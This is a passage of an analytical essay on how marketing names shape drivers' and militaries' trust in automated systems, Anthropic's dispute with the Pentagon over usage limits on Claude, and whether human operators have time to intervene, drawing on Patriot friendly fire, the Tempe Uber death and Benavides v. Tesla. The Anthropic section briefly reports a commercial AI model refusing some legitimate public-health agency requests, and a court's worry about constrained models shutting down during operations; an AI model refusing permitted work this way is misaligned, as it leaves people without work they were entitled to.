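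The AI Act covers part of this gap. A company that changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants could take on these duties.

### What a name leads drivers to believe

The evidence on expectations is better for cars than for other autonomous products. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. The survey covered five level 2 systems, in which the driver must still watch the road. Interviewers gave each driver the names of two of these systems, chosen at random, and asked which activities would be safe while each system was on. They gave no other information about the systems, including their brands.

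According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48 per cent of people asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 per cent or less for each of the other system names. People were also much more likely to think they could safely read a book or send a text message with "Autopilot". Six per cent thought it would be fine to nap, compared with 3 per cent for the other systems.

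About 800 people answered for each name, which gives a margin of error of roughly 3.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference in answers about taking hands off the wheel. Because the names were assigned at random, the people who heard "Autopilot" were also unlikely to be more trusting than the rest. However, some of them probably knew the name from the news, so the survey measured the effect of its reputation as well as that of the word itself. The answers also didn't match what the systems could do. Cadillac's Super Cruise, one of the other names, did let drivers take their hands off the wheel in the right conditions.

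Tesla rejected the conclusion, telling Digital Trends that the survey did not represent Tesla owners or people who had used Autopilot, and that it gives owners clear guidance before and during use. Tesla added that if IIHS objected to the name "Autopilot", it presumably objected to "automobile" too. The point about owners is fair, because few of the people surveyed had used such a system. But everyone is inexperienced on their first drive, and a friend who borrows the car may know little about the system beyond its name.

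The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, the research charity of an American motoring association, published an experiment in 2020 that varied a system's description as well as its name. It introduced 90 drivers to the same level 2 system, either as "AutonoDrive", with an emphasis on its abilities and convenience, or as "DriveAssist", with an emphasis on its limits and the driver's responsibility. The "AutonoDrive" group tended to overestimate the system, and were more likely to think a driver would be comfortable eating or using a handheld phone with it switched on. They did so even though 42 per cent of them thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11 per cent of the "DriveAssist" group.

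The groups were small, and because the name and the description changed together, the experiment can't show which mattered more. That may not be important to a regulator, since buyers usually get both.

### From beliefs to conduct

In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) surveyed about 600 regular users of Cadillac's Super Cruise, Tesla's Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Fifty-three per cent of Super Cruise users and 42 per cent of Autopilot users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 12 per cent of ProPILOT Assist users. IIHS suggested that marketing might be part of the reason. Television advertisements for Super Cruise had shown drivers clapping along to music, while the word "Assist" suggests help for a driver. But the systems also worked differently, and people who want a car to drive itself may choose a Cadillac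 or a Tesla.

Observation of real drivers suggests that habit strongly affects how people use a system, whatever it is called. IIHS and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology filmed 20 volunteers over a month in cars with different amounts of automation. By the end, those using Volvo's Pilot Assist, despite its cautious name, were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as looking at a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. With so few drivers, the exact size of the change is uncertain.

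There is strong evidence that names and descriptions change what people believe about a system, but much weaker evidence that they change what people do behind the wheel. They probably have some effect on behaviour, because a driver who thinks reading is safe has one less reason not to read. Researchers could test this directly by giving new owners the same car, varying the system's name and the sales talk, and recording for several months how long the owners look away from the road.

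Sellers can also correct expectations. In a separate IIHS study, 80 volunteers watched videos of a Mercedes dashboard and tried to tell what the car was doing. Half of them first had a short introduction to the symbols. Most people without the introduction struggled to tell when lane centring was inactive. Many of those who had it could tell, but they often couldn't explain why lane centring had stopped. Both groups struggled to understand what the car was doing when it had not yet detected a vehicle ahead. A few minutes of instruction at the dealership would help, but a clearer display would reach every driver, including those who bought the car second-hand.

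### Restricting the words

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, accused Tesla in July 2022 of misleading advertising. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a claim on Tesla's website that the system was designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars needed a driver to watch the road throughout. Tesla stated this on the website, but the department argued that the disclaimer contradicted the claim and did not remedy it.

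Tesla answered that the California DMV had known about the names for years without objecting, and that it told drivers plainly to stay attentive. After a hearing in 2025, an administrative judge found the marketing misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV adopted the finding in December 2025, but it put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before any suspension of sales. Tesla said publicly that no customer had come forward to report a problem.

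In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and would keep its licences. Tesla had already added the word "Supervised" to "Full Self-Driving". Tesla also sued to overturn the finding against it.

Tesla's point about the lack of customer complaints is weaker than it sounds, because drivers who wrongly believe a claim have no reason to complain until something goes wrong. In August 2025, a Florida jury had also held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot. Still, the DMV took more than three and a half years to get Tesla to stop using a name in its advertisements, and people who bought their cars during that time had already formed their expectations.

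A system's name is also only part of its marketing. In May 2024 NHTSA wrote to Tesla about its social media account, which had shared customers' posts, including one from someone who had used Full Self-Driving to get to a hospital during a heart attack. The agency thought such posts conflicted with Tesla's instruction that the driver must stay in control. Tesla replied that its manual and other materials told owners the car was not autonomous. Regulators can ban a word, but they can't easily stop a customer's enthusiastic video from having the same effect.

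Britain's Automated Vehicles Act deals with both problems. Ministers can reserve particular words or symbols for authorised self-driving vehicles, and a business commits an offence if it uses a reserved term to promote any other vehicle to the public. If ministers reserved "driverless", a prosecutor would only have to show that a dealer had used the word to promote an unauthorised car to the public. A separate offence covers communications likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally on British roads. This could apply to a video of a driver asleep on the motorway, even if it contained no reserved word. This offence is harder to prove, since a court would have to decide what viewers were likely to think.

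China acted faster, after a crash that killed three people in March 2025. A Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui province, seconds after its driver-assistance system had warned the driver. Xiaomi said the car detected an obstacle, issued the warning and began to slow down before the driver took over. In April the industry ministry summoned nearly 60 representatives of carmakers and suppliers. It told them to stop exaggerating in their advertisements and to call level 2 systems "combined assisted driving", together with the SAE level, instead of using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving".

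The ministry also restricted remote software updates and the testing of unfinished features on customers' cars. If crashes fell afterwards, researchers would struggle to separate the effect of the wording from that of better software. The wording is still worth changing because a carmaker loses little by describing its product accurately, but the change isn't evidence that drivers pay more attention.

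### Advertised autonomy in a weapon

Arms makers looking for buyers have an incentive to emphasise autonomy, unlike a carmaker accused of overselling it. The Turkish company STM marketed its Kargu, a small rotor drone that carries an explosive charge, as an "autonomous" attack drone. In its sales material, STM said the drone could use onboard image processing and machine learning against fixed or moving targets.

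In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated from Tripoli the year before. The panel wrote that operators had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". Newspapers soon reported that a drone might have killed people on its own for the first time.

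The report doesn't establish that. It doesn't name anyone killed by a Kargu-2, or explain how the panel knew which mode an operator used in any particular attack. The word "remotely" would also fit a drone under a person's direct control. Wreckage can show which model was used, but usually not whether a person chose the target, so an investigator without the flight data may have to rely mostly on the manufacturer's description.

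STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia in June 2021 that the Kargu drone could not choose and attack a target by itself because an operator had to press the button. His account is compatible with the sales material if the drone navigates and follows a target by itself after a person has approved the attack. But an army that notices only the word "autonomous" may plan to use the drone where its radio link doesn't reach.

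At a Red Cross conference, Conroy, an Australian researcher on military AI, urged people not to believe the defence industry's "marketing and hype" that autonomous weapons are precise and accurate simply because they involve AI (*Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2024). An officer who believes these claims may set a larger search area or a longer mission than the test results justify. A legal reviewer can guard against this by asking for the trial results and ignoring the advertised accuracy.

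### When the seller forbids a use

Contracts seem to give a seller more direct influence than advertisements do. For physical products this influence is often slight, because buyers can pass them on. In April 2022, for example, DJI suspended business in Russia and Ukraine to keep its drones out of combat, but soldiers on both sides continued to fly them. Conroy lists Syria, Yemen, Sudan and Myanmar among the other conflicts in which fighters have adapted commercial drones.

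Anthropic dealt with a single known buyer, the US government, whose defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the defence department told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to accept use of Claude "for all lawful uses" on a new platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, citing the company's training and testing, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences.

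The court called the military usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. The company could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or shut down a model it had delivered. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can sometimes intervene. In 2025 it refused some requests from the CDC, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. This gives some support to the department's worry that an AI model might refuse a legitimate task, although the military used a different version.

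At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would exclude the company as a "supply chain risk", or might use emergency powers to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. In an order, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, described Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses by contract as the "impetus" for the designation.

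The department had practical objections. A senior official told Axios that it was often unclear what the two categories covered, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each case with a supplier (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Under Secretary Emil Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had indicated at a December 2025 meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. If an urgent operation depended on such a call, the supplier would in effect have a role at the stage of use. Anthropic answered that military decisions belonged to the department and that it had never objected to a particular operation. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

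Thayer (2026) made the government's case more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute. Thayer argued that a company may decline the government's business, but that armed forces face uncertainty when a supplier they depend on keeps control over lawful uses.

Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair procedure. Lin also found that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. But Lin accepted that the department was free to buy its AI from another company.

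On 25 September the appeals court upheld the separate designation 2–1. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and had seen no evidence of malice by the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

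The majority's concern applies better to a model that refuses tasks than to a contract clause, which can't shut anything down. At that hearing, the two other judges also worried more broadly that the model was an unpredictable "black box". In the California case, however, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling too, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

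The Pentagon has stopped using Claude. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, cited a BBC report of 5 October that the change was planned for the end of August but came later because Claude was part of several systems. One was Maven Smart System, a data platform run by the company Palantir that sorts and analyses intelligence. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement was complete and had not affected operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*.

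Anthropic's refusal kept its own model out of uses it considered unsafe, but could not control how the armed forces used other companies' models. The department expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI during the dispute. It still had to spend months removing Claude, so a supplier whose product is hard to replace has some bargaining power. That power would be much greater if its competitors insisted on the same limits. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers and none of them had raised these concerns.

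## Can the last person intervene, and who answers when they cannot?

The person at the controls might be able to stop a weapon that is about to fire, which a supplier's contract can't do. Governments and manufacturers often point to this person as proof that humans are in control, but that is true only if the person has time to notice a problem, understand it and act before the harm occurs. In air defence and on the road, people with a working override have sometimes lacked that time, or have had it but were looking elsewhere.

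### Patriot crews in Iraq

In March and April 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets over Iraq, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The batteries had mistaken both jets for enemy missiles, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). Patriot can run in automatic or semi-automatic mode, according to a CNAS account (2017) by a psychologist who first encountered the system in the 1970s.

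The Defense Science Board (2005) found that the Patriot crews followed a largely automatic procedure and had learned in training to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of fighting, Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

With so many friendly flights, even very accurate software produces unreliable alarms. Suppose it mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, that makes about four false alarms alongside nine real missiles, so nearly a third of the alarms are wrong. The actual result was not far from this, as the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, which corresponds to two jets out of 11 targets. Patriot hit about one in 20,000 of all friendly flights, but a crew looking at an alarm needs to know the 18 per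 cent figure.

The crews also had reasons to fire when in doubt. Course slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to four minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and six to seven for another. The slides include an estimate that failing to launch could lead to thousands of deaths, and launching at a friendly aircraft to fewer than ten.

Other people had missed earlier chances to prevent the Tornado's loss. According to Energy Daily, a Royal Air Force inquiry found that the main identification system had failed and that the battery had not loaded the codes it needed to read a simpler signal used by all coalition aircraft. The inquiry also blamed the generic criteria programmed into Patriot for recognising missiles that home in on radars. Such an attack was unlikely because no Iraqi aircraft were flying, but the system had no Iraq-specific data to reflect this. The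 Defense Science Board added that the main identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

To save the Tornado, an operator would therefore have had to disbelieve the software with little independent information. The board described a Patriot battery as "very much alone", because its links to other radars and headquarters were weak. It recommended more operator control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Slowing every launch to protect friendly aircraft might have weakened that missile defence.

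### Operators who mostly watch

The Patriot crews' difficulty is common in air defence, according to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021). The study catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and examined how people worked with four involved in disasters: Patriot and the systems that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020.

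As machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision. Bode and Watts describe the roles left to them as "minimal but impossibly complex". An operator may have little to do for hours, then have to decide within moments whether a fast calculation is wrong.

Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control over a particular attack. Operators must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses. They must understand the situation around them. They must also be able to scrutinise the machine's choice instead of over-trusting it. Operators should also have an abort button, but it satisfies none of these conditions. Bode and Watts consider training necessary but insufficient, since it can't give operators time or information they lack.

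The study gives better evidence of how control fails than of how often it fails. Its four detailed cases are all failures, so they can't show how many mistaken attacks operators have prevented. People made some of the errors. US Navy investigators found that the cruiser's system had recorded Flight 655 climbing, while crew members reported it descending towards the ship.

Even so, the findings weaken the exception that Amoroso and Tamburrini would make for supervised defensive weapons. Bode and Watts argue that decades of using these weapons have quietly established a low standard for human control, while diplomats were trying to agree on a higher one. In practice, a supervisor who can't scrutinise the machine's choice has almost no part in the attack.

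### How long a driver needs

Researchers have measured drivers' responses much more often than those of weapon crews. In a 2017 study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton put 26 people in a driving simulator and let them take over from the automation at their own pace. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for drivers who were reading, but the slowest took more than 20 seconds in both conditions. A 2019 review of 129 studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues, which included many urgent situations, found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking away from the road.

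These figures mostly measure when drivers start to steer or brake, not how well they drive. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, cites older studies in which drivers needed about ten seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 to regain adequate control. Wagner also notes that machines make different errors from people, such as misidentifying an object, so drivers find these errors hard to anticipate.

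A warning timed for the average driver will be too short for many others. In Eriksson and Stanton's study, a ten-second warning would be enough for the median driver but not for the slowest. In a fleet of a million cars, even 1 per cent of drivers is 10,000 people.

### When a veto is real

A simple sum shows whether a person has time to intervene:

margin = warning time − (time to notice + time to understand + time to act)

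Whatever is written in the manual, the person can't prevent the harm unless there is enough time both for them to act and for the machine to respond.

The crash that led to *Benavides v. Tesla* provides realistic numbers. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He was pressing the accelerator, which had raised the speed to 62 miles per hour, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

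The distances come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). McGee accepted that an attentive driver could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. According to the owner's manual, the collision warning system had a range of up to 525 feet. At 62 miles per hour, a car covers 1,000 feet in 11 seconds and 525 feet in 5.8 seconds.

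If hard braking reduces the speed by 15 miles per hour every second, the car stops in 4.1 seconds. It covers as much road as it would in half that time at its initial speed, so braking uses up 2.1 seconds of the warning. Assume that an attentive driver needs two seconds to notice, understand and start braking, and that a distracted driver needs three.

| Situation | Warning time | Notice, understand and start braking | Used up by braking | Margin |
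|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive driver sees the junction at 1,000 feet | 11.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.1 s | 6.9 s |
| Distracted driver hears a chime at 525 feet | 5.8 s | 3.0 s | 2.1 s | 0.7 s |
| Same driver and chime, at 45 mph | 8.0 s | 3.0 s | 1.5 s | 3.5 s |
| Driver needs ten seconds to regain control, chime at 525 feet | 5.8 s | 10.0 s | 2.1 s | −6.3 s |
| Distracted driver gets an alert 1.65 seconds before impact | 1.7 s | 3.0 s | 2.1 s | −3.4 s |

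The last row is closest to what happened. Both sides accepted that Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before the crash, although the court's order also records that McGee received no alert in the final 66 seconds. A driver who braked at full force as soon as that alert appeared would still have hit the Tahoe at about 28 miles per hour. The chime at 525 feet is hypothetical, since the collision warning never sounded. Tesla maintained that its engineers had designed the warning for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked one.

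Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road until McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator. If the car had stayed at 45, a chime at 525 feet would have left him 2.8 more seconds to spare.

The same calculation applies to weapons. As with the unmanned patrol boat, designers can give a slow operator a firmer veto by making the weapon wait for approval. In missile defence, however, the incoming missile would then get through whenever the margin was negative, so armies resist making the weapon wait.

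### Keeping the person attentive

The largest margin in the table depends on the driver watching the road, and many cars do little to ensure that. In March 2024 IIHS published its first ratings of the safeguards in level 2 systems. It looked at whether the systems monitor the driver's gaze and hands, how quickly their warnings escalate, and what the car does if the driver never responds. It rated 11 of 14 systems poor, two marginal, one (in a Lexus) acceptable, and none good. The ratings assess only design, so they don't show how many crashes better safeguards would prevent.

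Drivers can also learn to satisfy a monitor without paying more attention. In a separate IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla for a month and covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings, but only 72 escalated. Drivers usually nudged the wheel within about three seconds, which stopped the warning but didn't prove that they had looked at the road.

In the three months McGee owned the car, Autopilot locked him out 23 times for inattention, often less than ten minutes after the previous lockout. He frequently stopped, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he had already been locked out once and was one chime away from another lockout. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. An engineer who testified for the victims' side proposed disabling the steering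 function for a week after three lockouts, which would have required no new hardware.

An override can cause harm. In Texas, a Tesla driver overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and the car hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Engineers who give the human the final say have to accept that the human will sometimes be wrong.

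### Moral crumple zones and quasi-automation

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish applies the term to a human operator who absorbs the blame for a failure over which they had limited control. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish's cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. On Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected after the speed sensors iced over, leaving the pilots to handle a problem that automation had given them little chance to practise.

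Wagner uses the term *quasi-automation* for processes that are automated except for a person included only as a rubber stamp. One of Wagner's examples is border police whose software suggests which passengers to search. Wagner cites a figure that EU border guards have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, and adds that officers will seldom ignore a lead from the system. The claim about ignoring leads is weaker than the timing figure because it rests partly on private conversations.

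Wagner argues that lawmakers often regulate either human decisions or automated ones, so an organisation can escape rules on automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, when it held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Wagner suspects that drivers in self-driving cars serve a similar purpose, which is to reassure the public and to be someone who can be held legally liable.

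Both ideas are persuasive when the margin is negative. They are less persuasive when the person could have acted but chose to do something else. Most real cases involve some of each.

### Does sharing control dilute responsibility?

The claim from the 2018 weapons talks that spreading control does not dilute responsibility appears only in the chair's summary. The conclusions in the United Nations report, which governments adopted, require that humans "at all times remain accountable" for decisions on the use of force, but do not specify which humans.

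The chair's summary describes what ought to happen, but whom courts and investigators hold responsible in practice depends heavily on the type of law. In most criminal cases, prosecutors must prove that a particular person was seriously at fault. If ten engineers, managers and officials each made a modest mistake, perhaps none of them committed a crime, while the operator who looked away did. A civil court can add up small faults and divide the damages among those responsible.

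Proposals to hold early decision-makers to account, such as the Hoover Institution essay's call for investigators to look at earlier stages, are meant to correct this imbalance. Criminal law offers some precedent. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence of murder over Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, for their roles in obtaining and deploying the missile launcher, although it could not identify who had fired. This case was easier than most because the men had wanted a weapon to shoot down aircraft, whereas an engineer who set a poor threshold years earlier had no such intention.

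### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. Uber had hired Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel and take over when necessary.

Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and lost track of her path each time the classification changed. It had no provision for people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing. The software identified the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact but did not brake for another second, because Uber had built in a delay to avoid reacting to false alarms. The audible alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

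Nobody could have responded to that alert. But Vasquez's job was to watch the road, and the board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Vasquez was streaming a television programme on a phone. Her lawyers said she had been listening to it, not watching.

The board named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to guard against their growing complacency. The other factors it cited were Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. Uber had recently cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and it disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

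In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez faced a charge of negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so no civil jury decided how to divide the fault.

Investigators therefore found failings at almost every touch point, while the criminal case covered only the moment of use. Vasquez partly fits Elish's description, because she bore the criminal responsibility for a failure her employer had contributed to. But she also neglected a duty she could have performed.

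### A jury divides the fault

In Florida, Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to end the *Benavides* case before trial because McGee had admitted that watching the road was his responsibility. In June 2025 Bloom allowed the claims of defective design and inadequate warnings to go to a jury. Under Florida law, an injury can have more than one legal cause if each contributed substantially. Bloom found enough evidence that Autopilot's design had made drivers complacent and that McGee had expected the car to avoid a collision.

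In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee had settled separately and was not a defendant. The jury put compensatory damages at about $129 million, and Tesla's share was $42.57 million. The consumer website CarComplaints, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, breaks that share down into $19.47 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to $242.57 million. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

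Three design choices were at issue: letting Autopilot run on that road, monitoring drivers by their hands on the wheel instead of with a camera, and not braking for hazards outside the lane. Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that McGee alone had caused the crash and that no car in 2019 could have prevented it. The plaintiffs' experts had also conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone without Autopilot. This is a serious weakness in the evidence on causation, since drivers also drop phones in cars that cannot steer themselves.

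*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane would make some cars brake for no reason, and that large verdicts will discourage makers from offering safety features. The first point is fair, but it doesn't apply to restricting Autopilot to certain types of road. Cadillac already did this with Super Cruise, as the plaintiffs' experts testified. Tesla's own cruise control also had a lower speed limit off highways, so the car could evidently tell different types of road apart.

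Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked that court to overturn the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million. The appeal was still pending in July.

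If the verdict stands, it will show that an American court can hold a carmaker answerable for design and warnings even when the driver was mostly to blame. Tesla had pointed out that SAE's guidance left the driver to choose when to use such features, but following that industry guidance did not protect it. The jury did not have to say how much weight it gave each design flaw, so other carmakers can't tell from the verdict which change would have been enough.

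It also mattered that the victims were not driving. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, and Marquette University Law School notes that under most states' rules a driver who was 67 per cent at fault would have collected nothing. The same design flaw can therefore cost the maker a large sum or nothing, depending on whether it injures the driver or someone else.

Courts also depend on records from the car. Tesla had assured the plaintiffs that there was no further crash data, but an outside researcher managed to retrieve some, and in October 2025 the judge penalised the company for "willful" violations, Electrek reports. In an August motion, Tesla had denied any cover-up and called the dispute over data irrelevant to the crash. If only the maker can read the recorder, outsiders will struggle to trace a failure to the car's design.

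### Deciding in advance who answers

The Tempe case was a prosecution of an employee testing an unfinished system, while the later case was a civil claim against the seller of a finished product, so the two don't show that courts have become tougher on companies. In both, it took years to settle who was responsible for the crash.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act partly settles in advance who answers for a car that drives itself. It requires a designated body for every authorised car. While an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives. The immunity ends if the car asks the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. The engineers and officials who set that time therefore also decide when the blame passes to the driver. If the limit is 10 seconds, a driver who needs 20 could be liable for how the car drives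 before they have control.
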